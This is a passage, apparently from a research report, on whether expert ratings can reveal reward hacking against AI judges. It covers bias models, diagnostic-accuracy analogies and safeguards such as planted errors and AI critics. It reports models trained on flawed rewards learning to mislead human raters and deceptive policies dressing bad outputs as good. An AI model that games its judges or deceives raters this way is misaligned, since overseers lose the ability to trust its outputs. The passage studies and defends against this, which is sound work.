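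The programming reward also shows that high agreement with human raters can be weak evidence that a reward is reliable. Wen and colleagues based the reward on two easy tests because raters in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Its verdicts correlated with the raters' at 0.59, and the raters' verdicts correlated with each other at 0.63, so the reward would almost have passed a test of parity with humans. But the raters shared its main weakness, and a developer who used their approval as the reference would have counted a 14.3-point gain, most of which was not real.

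When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers directly, the models improved and misled raters far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused most of the problem. The models are old and very small by current standards, and the raters were competent readers and programmers, not leading specialists, so the exact rates are weak evidence of how a cardiologist would judge a current model. The mechanism is still relevant because the deceptive policies that Liu and colleagues trained in 2026 also learned to present bad outputs as good ones, though only AI judges rated them.

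### Errors in advice about medicines

Specialists may prefer the right answer and still miss errors in the wrong one. Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, collected 70 questions about drug treatment that clinicians had sent to an advice service at Hannover Medical School in 2023. Three doctors with different amounts of experience compared the service's original answers with answers from GPT-3.5, the free version of ChatGPT at that time. They also noted whether each answer contained anything factually wrong:

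| Rater | Years of experience | Chatbot answers flagged | Physicians' answers flagged | Preferred the physicians' answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 1 | 45.7% | 5.7% | 98.6% |
| Advanced | 4 | 32.9% | 7.1% | 97.1% |
| Expert | 23 | 55.7% | 17.1% | 100% |

All three raters almost always preferred the physicians' answers, although the chatbot's were longer, with a median of 186 words against 77. Length and fluency clearly did not sway them. But they disagreed considerably about which answers contained errors (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.486, against 0.943 for their preferences).

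Krichevsky and colleagues attribute the expert's higher count to greater expertise. No answer key exists to confirm this, and some of the flags on the physicians' answers concerned missing rather than false information. If the expert was right about all 39 flagged chatbot answers, the advanced rater, who flagged 23, caught at most 59% of them, and the beginner, who flagged 32, caught at most 82%. The beginner may have flagged more than the advanced rater because of a background in clinical toxicology, which is closer to the subject than the advanced rater's general internal medicine, but this is a guess because there was only one doctor at each level.

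The chatbot's mistakes could have harmed patients. It described tazobactam, a component of some antibiotic treatments, as a sedative, and Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller. A rater who missed such a mistake would still have had other reasons to prefer the physician's answer, so the nearly unanimous preferences are weak evidence of how well each rater checked the facts. But when a developer compares two versions of a policy, both answers may contain convincing errors, and perhaps neither is good enough to make the choice easy.

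Distrust of AI could also explain the near-unanimity, because the blinding failed and the raters recognized the chatbot's answers in 98.6% to 100% of cases. The raters also co-wrote the study. It is therefore more useful as evidence of how often doctors miss errors than of how strongly they prefer human answers.

### Physicians given wrong AI advice

Clinical experiments can measure more directly how much a wrong answer sways experts, because researchers know the right one. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms for signs of cancer, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first ten images, which established trust in the system, and deliberately wrong for 12 of the next 40.

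When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced ones, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The drop was about two fifths smaller for the very experienced group than for the inexperienced group, but the very experienced radiologists still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. The two groups had been almost equally accurate before, so skill at the task alone was a poor predictor of how well someone would resist bad advice.

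*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports an experiment in which wrong AI advice made 223 health professionals less accurate at diagnosis than they were without help. Non-specialists and junior trainees were more likely to agree with incorrect outputs, and people relied on the AI more when its answer was harder to check. Explanations of the AI's reasoning did not consistently help and sometimes increased trust in wrong recommendations.

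However, rating an answer is a different task from using it to make a diagnosis, and *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* measured both. When an AI model gave a biased response about a patient with a rare blood disease, physicians' own answers often stayed the same or got worse, and showing them the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect. Yet the same physicians were much more likely to rate biased responses as neutral or negative. The estimates are very imprecise. For the effect on physicians' own answers, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 6 to nearly 5,900. Still, physicians can apparently distrust an answer even when they can't give a better one, and an expert check only requires them to distrust it.

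*A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomized trial of AMIE, Google's medical AI system, in which general cardiologists also identified clinically significant fabrications most of the time. They found such fabrications in 6.5% of AMIE's responses. Their work with the system contained fewer errors overall and was preferred more often. In one example, AMIE reported a feature of a heart scan that the record did not explicitly mention. A cardiologist with the record at hand can check a claim like that quickly.

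### Knowledge, time and the means to check

Experts are least likely to be taken in by weak work when their expertise covers whatever makes it look convincing. Mathematical training helped people discount a meaningless equation, and expertise in neuroscience helped them discount irrelevant brain scans. General education and long experience of reading research gave much less protection. Väth and colleagues found that even a specialist can approve an empty explanation, so matching raters to the subject reduces the risk but does not remove it. Some outputs may also need more than one kind of specialist, such as a clinical research plan that depends on an unusual statistical method.

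Time matters too, although none of these experiments varied it directly. The passages in Wen and colleagues' reading task averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words. They take about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, but the raters had only three minutes. People working without a time limit wrote the answer key, so careful readers could do the task. More time would probably not have helped Dr Fox's audience as much. They had half an hour to discuss the lecture and still did not notice that it made no sense, probably because they did not know the subject.

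Raters also need a check that can catch the error. The programmers in Wen and colleagues' study could have caught errors by running the code, but they used the kind of simple tests that the model had learned to pass in training. A program's full set of tests, an original trial report or a patient's record can show things that the output does not. The equivalent check for a research idea is to carry it out, which costs far more than reading it. Si and colleagues' 43 projects cost roughly $123,000, not counting computing, at $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus for each researcher and $50 for each review.

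## Why expert ratings may be an upper bound on quality

Experts who give credit for padding or accept a convincing error will overstate the improvement. If they err only in that direction, their ratings are still useful as an upper bound on the true improvement. A simple model of the judge's and the experts' biases shows when this bound exists and how loose it can be.

### Deriving the bound

Let ΔQ be the true change in quality from the untrained policy to the trained one. The judge's average score also includes bias, the amount by which the judge overrates or underrates the outputs. Training changes the outputs, which can shift the judge's bias by Δb_J and the experts' bias by Δb_E. If the judge and the experts use the same scale and bias simply adds to quality, then

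judge's gain = ΔQ + Δb_J

experts' gain = ΔQ + Δb_E.

Subtracting the experts' gain from the judge's gives the judge–expert gap:

gap = Δb_J − Δb_E.

Δb_J measures exploitation because it is the part of the judge's reported gain that does not come from better work. If Δb_E is zero or positive, the experts' gain is an upper bound on the true improvement, ΔQ. The gap between the judge's gain and the experts' gain is then a lower bound on exploitation.

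Suppose that quality rises by 0.2 points, the judge's bias by 1.5 and the experts' bias by 0.6. The judge's scores then rise by 1.7 and the experts' ratings by 0.8. The difference between these gains is 0.9, which understates the true exploitation of 1.5, and the experts' ratings rise four times as much as quality does.

Now suppose that quality falls by 0.4 points while both biases rise as before. The experts report a gain of 0.2, although the work got worse. The gap is still 0.9, because ΔQ drops out of the subtraction. The table adds a case in which experts underrate the new outputs:

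| Case | ΔQ | Δb_J | Δb_E | Judge's gain | Experts' gain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small improvement | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Work got worse | −0.4 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Experts underrate a larger improvement | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

A developer would see the same three results in the last two cases, although quality fell in one and rose in the other. The check provides only two measurements for three unknowns, so the developer cannot tell from the average ratings alone which case is real.

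A developer can still ask how much of the judge's added bias the experts would have to share for the whole improvement to be an illusion. If experts share a fraction s of it, then Δb_E = s × Δb_J, and setting ΔQ to zero gives

s = experts' gain ÷ judge's gain.

If the judge's ratings rise by 1.7 and the experts' by 0.8, the experts would have to share 47% of the judge's added bias for the true improvement to be zero. If the judge's ratings rise by 1.1 and the experts' by 0.2, sharing 18% is enough. A small expert gain next to a large judge gain is therefore weak evidence of improvement, even if the expert gain is statistically significant.

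Experts' random mistakes pull win rates based on their ratings towards 50%, so an uncorrected win rate can be too low to serve as an upper bound even if the experts are unbiased. Developers should correct for this noise first, then use the upper end of the confidence interval as the limit.

### Why training can increase the experts' bias

The policy never sees the experts' ratings, so it may seem odd that training could make them less accurate. But training reinforces whatever the judge overrates, and some of that also appeals to experts. Suppose that training against a judge produces three changes, none of which makes the answers better:

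| Change in the outputs | Added to judge's score | Added to experts' score | Added to gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answers | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| More confident claims | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Praise for the answer itself | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Total | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Experts give no credit for the self-praise, so all of its effect on the AI judge's score appears in the gap between that score and the expert rating. Only a third of the effect of the confident claims appears in the gap, because experts give them partial credit.

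The judge gives no reward for features that only experts overrate. There is no particular reason for training to make these features more or less common, so their effects are likely to be small or to cancel out. Features that both the judge and experts overrate all push the experts' ratings up, which is the main reason to expect Δb_E to be positive. This reason is strongest when the judge learned from human ratings.

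Wen and colleagues make a similar argument about models trained with a reward that imitates human approval. They distinguish true correctness, human ratings and the training reward, and argue that the reward inherits the raters' weaknesses. In their programming experiment, the raters' verdicts had a correlation of only 0.49 with true correctness but 0.59 with the training reward. The reward was therefore a better guide to what raters would accept than to whether a program worked.

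In terms of the model above, almost all of the rise in approval during that training was a rise in Δb_E. The error rate rose for 90% of the programmers, and for 71% and 76% of the raters in the two reading experiments, so a few gullible raters don't explain the rise in approval. One pair of programs resembles the case in which the work got worse. The trained model's program passed every test the raters wrote but only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program.

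Wen and colleagues also point out that exploiting humans is harder than exploiting the training reward. The policy gets direct feedback from the reward, but a trick affects human raters only if it carries over to them. Δb_E should therefore usually be smaller than Δb_J, which leaves a positive gap that the check can detect.

Repeated checks could make that gap less informative. If developers penalize every trick that experts notice, only the tricks that experts miss remain for the next round of training to reinforce. The gap would then shrink even if total exploitation did not. This is a prediction from the model, not an experimental result, but it gives developers a reason to be cautious about a gap that disappears after several rounds of fixes.

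### When experts underrate good work

The bound fails when Δb_E is negative, meaning experts underrate the trained policy's outputs more than they underrated the old ones. The gain in expert ratings is then too small, so the gap overstates exploitation. In the earlier example where experts underrated a larger improvement, the gap was 0.9 but true exploitation was 0.5.

Style is one possible cause. An expert may mark down a good answer because it reads as machine-written or doesn't follow the conventions of the expert's hospital or journal. If two versions of the policy have this fault to the same degree, the penalty cancels out when they are compared. It affects the comparison only if training changes the style, for example by adding stock phrases to answers whose content has improved.

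The same dislike can also push Δb_E in the other direction. If training removes the machine-sounding style without changing the content, experts may report that the content improved when it didn't. The writers who rejected ordinary AI fiction preferred the fine-tuned version after its style changed, although style is part of quality in fiction. For research and medical advice, the argument that experts penalize good work for its style rests on reasoning rather than a direct test.

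A rating scale with a maximum score also cannot record improvement beyond it. In the HealthBench data that Borgohain and Mariathas analysed, physicians marked criteria as met 77.0% of the time, so even a perfect policy could raise that rate by only 23 percentage points. An answer that already meets a criterion gets no extra credit for meeting it more fully. Experts who compare two answers directly can still prefer one, if they can see the difference.

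Experts may not see a flaw in a policy's output if the policy is better at the task than they are. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes MAI-DxO, an AI system that asks questions and orders tests in simulated cases before it gives a diagnosis. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 complex cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*, while physicians found it in 36% with textbooks and online references and in 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

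These cases had known answers, so the system could be scored without physicians' opinions. If physicians had instead been the reference, and had accepted only diagnoses that matched their own, they would have rejected a correct diagnosis from MAI-DxO in at least 47% of the complex cases. They would have approved every diagnosis from a weaker system that copied theirs, even though it would have been right in only 36% of cases. Replacing that system with MAI-DxO would have raised accuracy by 47 percentage points but lowered approval by at least as much.

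Real raters should do better than this, because recognizing a good answer is often easier than producing one. A physician who would never have thought of a rare disease can still see that a test result confirms it. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which physicians preferred AI answers to clinicians' answers on most qualities, so physicians don't automatically mark down answers that differ from what a colleague would write. That preference doesn't prove the AI answers were better, because experts can also prefer an answer for its persuasiveness.

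The choice of experts also matters. The physicians in the Microsoft study were generalists, according to KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), and teams of specialists might have scored much higher. But OpenAI's o1, a much older model, also outperformed physicians on several kinds of diagnostic reasoning, including real emergency cases, according to epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026).

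*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) cautions that most comparisons of this kind use simulated or written cases and do not establish that the systems are safe or effective in real care. This caution is less reassuring for an expert check, because the check also uses written cases. If a policy surpasses its raters anywhere, it may do so first on such cases.

### The same problem in medical testing

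Medical researchers face this problem when they evaluate a new diagnostic test. They rarely have a reference that is always right, so they compare the new test with an existing one that also makes mistakes. This comparison can overstate or understate the new test's accuracy, depending on whether the two tests make mistakes on the same patients.

If a new test and the reference standard make independent mistakes, the new test usually looks worse than it is. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, mention an early example from computer diagnosis. When researchers treat the physician's diagnosis as correct, the computer's error rate comes out too high, because every case where the computer is right and the physician is wrong counts against the computer. Random mistakes by experts can make an AI judge's error rate look too high in the same way.

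Hui and Walter showed that independence also lets researchers estimate both tests' error rates without knowing who is ill. Researchers apply both tests to two groups of people in which the disease is not equally common, and measure the share of each group with each of the four combinations of results. The four shares add up to 100%, so each group provides three independent figures, and the two groups provide six. There are also six unknowns: a false positive rate and a false negative rate for each test, and the share of people with the disease in each group. The researchers can therefore estimate all six.

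Hui and Walter tried this with two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. Using results from 555 people in a school district and 1,322 at a sanatorium, they estimated that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. When other researchers gave both tests to 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture, the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3% respectively. Hui and Walter's estimates were close to these figures, although their method didn't use the culture results.

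Exploitation would violate an assumption of this method if a developer applied it to outputs from before and after training. These two groups have different shares of good work, but the method also assumes that each test has the same error rates in both groups, and exploitation raises the judge's error rates between them. The method further assumes that the judge and the experts make mistakes independently. Vacek showed in 1985 that estimates of this kind become biased when the tests' errors are dependent.

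When a new test and the reference test tend to make the same mistakes, the new test looks better than it is. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a constructed example, which can be illustrated with 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have typhoid. The reference test detects 100 of the 200, and the new test detects 160, or 80%. If their mistakes are independent, the new test detects 80 of the 100 cases that the reference found, so its apparent detection rate is correct. If their mistakes are correlated at 0.4, the new test detects 96 of those 100 cases and 64 of the 100 that the reference missed. It then appears to detect 96% of cases, although it still detects 80%.

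The same problem as in the typhoid example arises when experts are the reference for serious errors in AI-written answers. If the experts catch half of these errors, an AI judge that catches 80% of all such errors would appear to catch 96%, because the errors it misses are mostly ones the experts miss too.

Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies*, give the general formula. The apparent detection rate is the true rate, minus a loss caused by the reference's false alarms, plus a term for shared errors:

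shared-error term = (π × c₁ + (1 − π) × c₀) ÷ r.

Here π is the share of people with the disease, and r is the share who test positive on the reference test. The covariances measure how much the two tests' results vary together, c₁ among people with the disease and c₀ among people without it. In the typhoid example, π is 0.2, c₁ is 0.08, c₀ is 0 and r is 0.1, so the term is 0.16. Because the reference has no false alarms, the apparent rate is 0.80 + 0.16 = 0.96.

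*Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) reports simulations in which errors in the reference could give a classifier with no more skill than a coin toss a high score on a popular accuracy measure.

Comparing two tests is often safer than measuring the accuracy of one, because errors in the reference partly cancel out. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* found in simulations that an imperfect reference can have a fairly limited effect on the difference between two tests. Strong bias appeared only when one test's errors were strongly correlated with the reference's errors and the other's were not. Training against a judge could create this imbalance. Before training, the judge and the experts may miss faults in different outputs, while after training they miss faults in the same outputs. Measured against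 expert ratings, the judge could then appear more accurate after training when it had become less accurate.

Statistical corrections are of limited help. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* tried several correction methods on simulated data in which the test and the reference shared errors, and all performed poorly. The methods assumed independent errors, and we can seldom tell from the ratings alone whether that assumption is true.

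Adding raters can even make the wrong one look unreliable. Torrance (1994), in *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*, studied estimates of observers' error rates when no perfect reference exists. Observers who shared errors looked more accurate than they were, while an independent observer looked less accurate. If two related AI judges and one physician rated the same answers, the physician could be the most accurate of the three and still appear the least reliable.

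### How to read the gap

A clear positive gap means that training increased the judge's bias more than the experts'. If experts have not started to underrate the work, true exploitation is at least as large as the gap. The result is most definite when the gap is positive and the expert gain is zero or less, because an upper bound of zero rules out any real improvement. An expert gain above zero is less conclusive, because bias that experts share with the judge could explain some or all of it.

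Before treating a positive gap as exploitation, a developer should consider whether the experts could recognize the improvement that the judge reported. If the experts justify their ratings by pointing to false claims or missing steps, exploitation is the more likely cause. If they mostly object to the tone, or admit that they could not follow the argument, the gap may partly reflect their own limits.

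If there is no gap between the judge's gain and the experts' gain, training may have left both biases unchanged, in which case the judge's gain is real, or it may have raised both by the same amount. For example, if quality did not change and both biases rose by 0.6, the judge and the experts would each report a gain of 0.6. An equal rise in bias is a serious possibility if the judge learned from human preferences, or if training made the outputs much longer or more assertive. A small sample can also fail to detect a real gap, so developers should report the gap's margin of error.

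A negative gap means the experts report more improvement than the judge. The judge may have missed a real gain, perhaps because it had already scored the untrained policy's outputs near the maximum or because its rubric leaves out the quality that improved. But the experts may have overrated the trained policy's outputs even more than the judge did. For example, if quality stays the same while the judge's bias rises by 0.3 and the experts' bias rises by 0.5, the gap is −0.2 even though the judge's entire reported gain is exploitation. This could happen with raters like the ResearchQA annotators, whose votes followed length more closely than the AI judges' verdicts did.

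## How expert ratings can be made harder to fool

Average ratings alone cannot distinguish a real improvement from an increase in the experts' own bias. Developers can measure that bias separately, or change the rating procedure so that the experts make fewer mistakes.

### Planted tests

In a planted test, researchers alter some outputs in a known way, mix them with unaltered ones and measure how far the experts' ratings move. The NeurIPS padding trial was a test of this kind. Researchers can use the measured shift to correct the experts' other ratings. Suppose experts rate a trained policy's answers 0.8 points higher than the untrained policy's, and the trained answers are three times as long. If tripling an answer's length with empty text raises the same experts' ratings by 0.5 points, the corrected gain is 0.3 points. This correction is too large if some of the policy's extra text is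 useful, and too small if that text is more convincing than the researchers' padding.

Researchers can measure what share of mistakes experts catch by planting errors in the outputs they rate. They need to do this with outputs from both before and after training, because a more persuasive style can hide errors. Suppose 20% of answers contain a serious error both before and after training, but experts catch 60% of the errors before and only 40% after. They will report errors in 12% of the old answers and 8% of the new ones, which looks like an improvement. If there are no false alarms, dividing each figure by its catch rate gives the true error rate of 20% both times.

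In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) developed a systematic way to plant medical errors and used it to test AI graders. They listed 13 types of error, including wrong doses, invented studies and under-triage (telling a patient to wait when the case is urgent). OpenAI's o3 answered questions from three medical benchmarks. Two AI models identified which errors would fit each answer, and a third inserted one error while leaving the rest of the text largely unchanged. A program checked the size of the edit, and another model checked that the error mattered and that the text still read naturally.

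AI graders then scored the original and altered answers separately, using each benchmark's own rubrics:

| Benchmark | Pairs | Original scored higher | Same score | Altered answer scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 1,921 | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% |
| LiveMedBench | 2,700 | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% |
| HealthBench Professional | 1,723 | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% |

Even the 31.1% probably overstates how often the error lowered the HealthBench rubric score. When Farrow and colleagues repeated the grading with the same model, 13.1% of the results changed. If such random changes favour either answer equally often, they cancel out, and the error itself lowered the score in only about 20% of pairs.

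Other graders did somewhat better. On a second set of 2,039 HealthBench pairs, GPT-4.1 scored the original answer higher in 30.8% of pairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 39.8% and GLM 5.2 in 40.9%. But GLM 5.2 also scored the altered answer higher in 17.2% of pairs.

The type of error made a large difference. The table shows the HealthBench results for 12 types, leaving out failure to ask for information, which had only six pairs. Clinicians also reviewed a sample of the altered answers, and the fifth column shows how often they thought the error could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment. The last column shows how often the rubric had no question-specific criterion about the altered content.

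| Planted error | Original higher | Same | Altered higher | Could change care | No relevant criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage | 72.8% | 23.6% | 3.7% | 100% | 24% |
| Wrong treatment | 60.5% | 34.0% | 5.6% | 94% | 45% |
| Treatment unsafe for this patient | 56.7% | 38.7% | 4.6% | 94% | 47% |
| Needless urgency | 46.6% | 41.8% | 11.6% | 72% | 47% |
| Omitted step or warning | 33.6% | 55.8% | 10.6% | 94% | 35% |
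| Wrong diagnosis | 31.3% | 56.0% | 12.7% | 78% | 41% |
| Overgeneralization | 20.3% | 69.7% | 9.9% | 67% | 64% |
| Wrong dose | 19.9% | 68.5% | 11.6% | 100% | 72% |
| Unsupported extra diagnosis | 19.0% | 66.8% | 14.2% | 72% | 80% |
| Invented evidence | 18.8% | 65.6% | 15.6% | 50% | 95% |
| Overconfidence | 17.8% | 72.6% | 9.6% | 67% | 79% |
| Wrong threshold | 15.8% | 71.9% | 12.3% | 100% | 88% |

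All the clinicians who reviewed wrong doses and thresholds thought these errors could change care, although there were only nine examples of each. Yet the errors rarely lowered the score, because few rubrics included the exact number. A policy trained with these rubrics would lose little reward for giving a wrong dose.

Farrow and colleagues also tried adding each error type to the rubric as a criterion. GPT-4.1 then flagged 90.6% of the answers with invented evidence. But when the researchers replaced the invented studies with real ones, it still labeled answers as fabricated in 29 out of 30 cases with studies published after 2024 and 8 out of 10 with older studies. A test with planted errors therefore needs sound items too, because otherwise a rater who rejects everything would get a perfect score.

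The clinicians saw the altered passages highlighted, so their reviews cannot show whether experts would notice such errors unaided. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested this with AI-written research reports. PhD-level specialists checked claims in reports on their own fields, and a quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers. The specialists knew that some claims were tests and that their full pay depended on passing them, but they judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly.

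Of the 143 test claims, 120 contained a planted error, so a rater who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. The specialists must have accepted at least 33 of the false claims, even if they wrongly rejected all 23 sound ones.

Expert time makes up most of the cost of planted tests. If a quarter of the items are planted, a check that needs 207 ordinary comparisons grows to 276. This adds about $5,900 if each comparison takes an hour and experts are paid Mercor's average rate of $86 an hour. Creating the errors is much cheaper. Farrow and colleagues spent $1,136 on AI services for their benchmark experiments, including the grading. Small tests are imprecise. If experts catch 60% of 40 planted errors, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points.

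Planted errors may also be easier for experts to catch than a trained policy's own errors, which have already got past the AI judge. A correction based on ordinary planted errors can therefore still overrate the policy.

### Checking claims before giving an overall rating

An expert who rates a whole answer may never check the sentence that makes it convincing. In claim checking, the expert or an AI model splits the answer into factual claims, and the expert checks each against a source before giving an overall rating. Huang and colleagues note that checking only the cited source is not enough, because that source may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked.

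In *CQA-Eval* (2025), experts took an average of 459.8 seconds to rate a clinical answer sentence by sentence and 239.3 seconds to rate it as a whole. The experts said that rating individual sentences let them be more accurate but was harder where context mattered.

Rating only three sentences per answer cut the time to about that of an overall rating. These ratings correlated above 0.8 with ratings of six sentences, but the three sentences were part of the six, which inflates the correlation. It would have been about 0.71 even if the sentence ratings had been unrelated to each other.

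Sampling claims can still give a good estimate of how many are false across a large set of answers, but it is a poor way to find one dangerous error in a particular answer. The answers that Farrow and colleagues split into claims had about 32 each, so if one claim in an answer were false, a random sample of three would include it only 9% of the time.

AI models can do some of the searching. Farrow and colleagues had GPT-4.1 check claims against web search results for 380 pairs of original and altered answers that had received the same rubric score. It picked out the planted error as a claim in 88.7% of cases and flagged 87.5% of those as unsupported, so it caught about 78% of the planted errors. But it also flagged the original text in 55.3% of cases. Some of those flags may have been correct, because nobody had verified the original answers.

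Experts can concentrate on claims where AI checkers disagree. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts reviewed 100 claims about heart disease that an AI checker had accepted, without knowing its verdicts. Five were wrong. The error rate was 27.3% for claims that a second AI judge had disputed and 2.2% for claims sampled at random, which is consistent with 3 errors in 11 claims and 2 in 89. Experts still need to check some undisputed claims.

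All five errors were small departures from the guidelines, such as a heart rate threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline gives 170. A physician reading for overall quality could easily miss such an error, but it is obvious with the guideline open. Claim checking does not find omissions, such as a missing warning, because there is no claim to check. It also does not show whether a true statement is useful, so experts still need to give an overall rating.

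### Resolving disagreements between experts

Adjudication adds a second round for outputs on which experts disagree. It can correct oversights by individual experts, especially if each expert must cite a source or passage. It can also show that the question was flawed. In the Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, Hisada and colleagues found one original criterion that gave 7 points for suggesting split or skipped doses of an antidepressant and another that deducted 10 for recommending such changes without consulting a psychiatrist, so an answer could receive both scores for the same advice. The review resolved the conflict by turning the 7-point reward into a 10-point penalty.

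In that project, two physicians independently marked whether an AI answer met each criterion. The research team settled their disagreements in a separate review led by its physician co-authors, which reduces the risk that the more confident of the two experts prevails. Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy here, since the specialists in Huang and colleagues' study reported high confidence while misjudging 39% of the test claims.

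The final labels scored 0.858 and 0.898 against the two sets of physicians' marks on balanced F1, an accuracy measure where 1 is a perfect match. The two sets scored only 0.756 against each other. Part of this improvement is automatic, because the final label on a disputed criterion always matches one of the two physicians.

Hisada and colleagues report that all nine AI grader configurations they tested matched the final labels more closely than the physicians matched each other. But against those labels, the best grader scored 0.851, slightly below both sets of physicians' marks. This comparison favored the physicians, because the final labels were based on their marks. The results do not show that the graders were better than individual physicians.

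A cheaper method is to ask a third expert for an independent verdict only when the first two disagree. On a yes-or-no question, this gives the same result as a majority vote of three experts. If the first two disagree on 24.4% of items, as in the Japanese study, this takes about 2.24 ratings per item instead of 3. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) instead combined ratings from a panel of physicians, so the reference depended less on any one physician.

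If experts discuss a case, they should first record their own verdicts, then exchange written reasons without names. Researchers should keep the first-round verdicts, because agreement after a discussion does not show how much the experts agreed independently. Adjudication also does not correct mistakes that all the experts make, because these never cause a dispute.

### AI critics

An AI critic points out possible flaws for the expert to examine. OpenAI tested this idea with CriticGPT, a model trained to criticize code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) reports that raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases involving naturally occurring errors. CriticGPT also caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, but it sometimes invented bugs. Contractors working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported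 fewer invented ones.

Huang and colleagues' experts raised their accuracy on the planted claims from 60.8% to 90.9% by reviewing AI verdicts. After their first attempt, they compared their labels with those of three successively stronger AI checkers and revised a label only if the AI's evidence was better. Some of the improvement may have come from seeing the same claims again.

A breakdown by claim, whose totals match the first of these three rounds, shows when the help worked:

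| Expert's first verdict | AI verdict | Share of claims | Expert right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 28.0% | 80% |
| Right | Wrong | 16.1% | 83% |
| Right | Right | 44.8% | 100% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 11.2% | 0% |

The last row is the most worrying for an expert check because when the expert and the AI made the same mistake, there was no disagreement to prompt another look. An assistant that resembles the AI judge would produce more such cases, particularly for the errors that training has reinforced.

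Suppose a policy produces 100 false claims that fool the judge, and unaided experts catch 60. A critic built on the same model as the judge might accept all 100. If experts then gave in to it as often as they did in Huang and colleagues' study, about 17% of the time, they would catch only about 50. This would narrow the gap between the judge and the experts even though the policy's outputs had not changed. A critic without the judge's weakness might flag all 100. If experts accepted its corrections on 80% of the claims they had missed, they would catch 92.

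A shared critique can also make experts' ratings more alike without making them more accurate. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), a small feasibility study, four people used the same AI critique to rate a conference paper and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are too few to establish an effect, but the study raises the concern that AI critiques anchor human judgment. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which reports two studies of human judges working with AI, concludes that it is hard to usefully help people who know that an AI is usually right.

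If experts believe flaws that a critic model has invented, they will underrate the output, and their ratings may no longer be an upper bound on quality. Developers should therefore use a critic from a different model family than the judge and the policy, and show its comments only after the expert has recorded a first rating. They can then report the ratings from before and after the critique separately, and plant errors to test whether the critic helps.

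Checking claims with AI is affordable. Huang and colleagues' checker cost $1.16 per claim with GPT-4.1 and was 83.4% accurate. Checking claims in groups of ten reduced the cost to $0.21 per claim and the accuracy to 76.3%. The project took more than 400 hours of human work for 944 claims, or about 25 minutes per claim. On the test set, the first round, which was unaided, took 65.5% of the experts' time, and the three later rounds took the rest.

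### Following up on outcomes

All the measures so far depend on somebody reading the output correctly. Outcome follow-up instead compares the rating with what happens when somebody acts on the output. This is the strongest check because a confident tone cannot change the result of an experiment. Si and colleagues used it to find that AI research ideas lost their lead once researchers carried them out. Claim checking could not have shown this because, as Huang and colleagues point out, the existing literature cannot settle questions that require new experiments.

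Researchers should run the follow-up as carefully as the ratings, by choosing the outputs at random, hiding their source from the people who carry them out, and deciding in advance what counts as success. Even Si and colleagues' final scores came from reviewers who read papers about the experiments, so good writing could still have influenced the scores. It would have less influence on a measurement chosen beforehand, such as accuracy on a fixed test.

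A single result is weak evidence about one idea, but developers can learn from many results how far ratings overestimate outcomes on average. If they carry out a random sample of the rated ideas and measure the outcomes on the same scale as the ratings, they can subtract the average overestimate from the other ratings. Expert ratings can correct a judge's average in the same way, but here the outcomes are the reference. Developers would need to estimate the correction separately for ideas generated before and after training.

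### Writing, research and advice

Fiction contains few claims to check, and no later event proves a story good. Sales are weak evidence of quality, because they depend on marketing and a manipulative text can be popular too. Planted tests are therefore the most useful safeguard for ratings of fiction. Researchers can add clichés or padding to a story, or remove a scene that the ending depends on, and see whether experts' ratings fall. Adjudication is less suitable, because experts may disagree about a story for good reasons, and a forced consensus would hide that disagreement.

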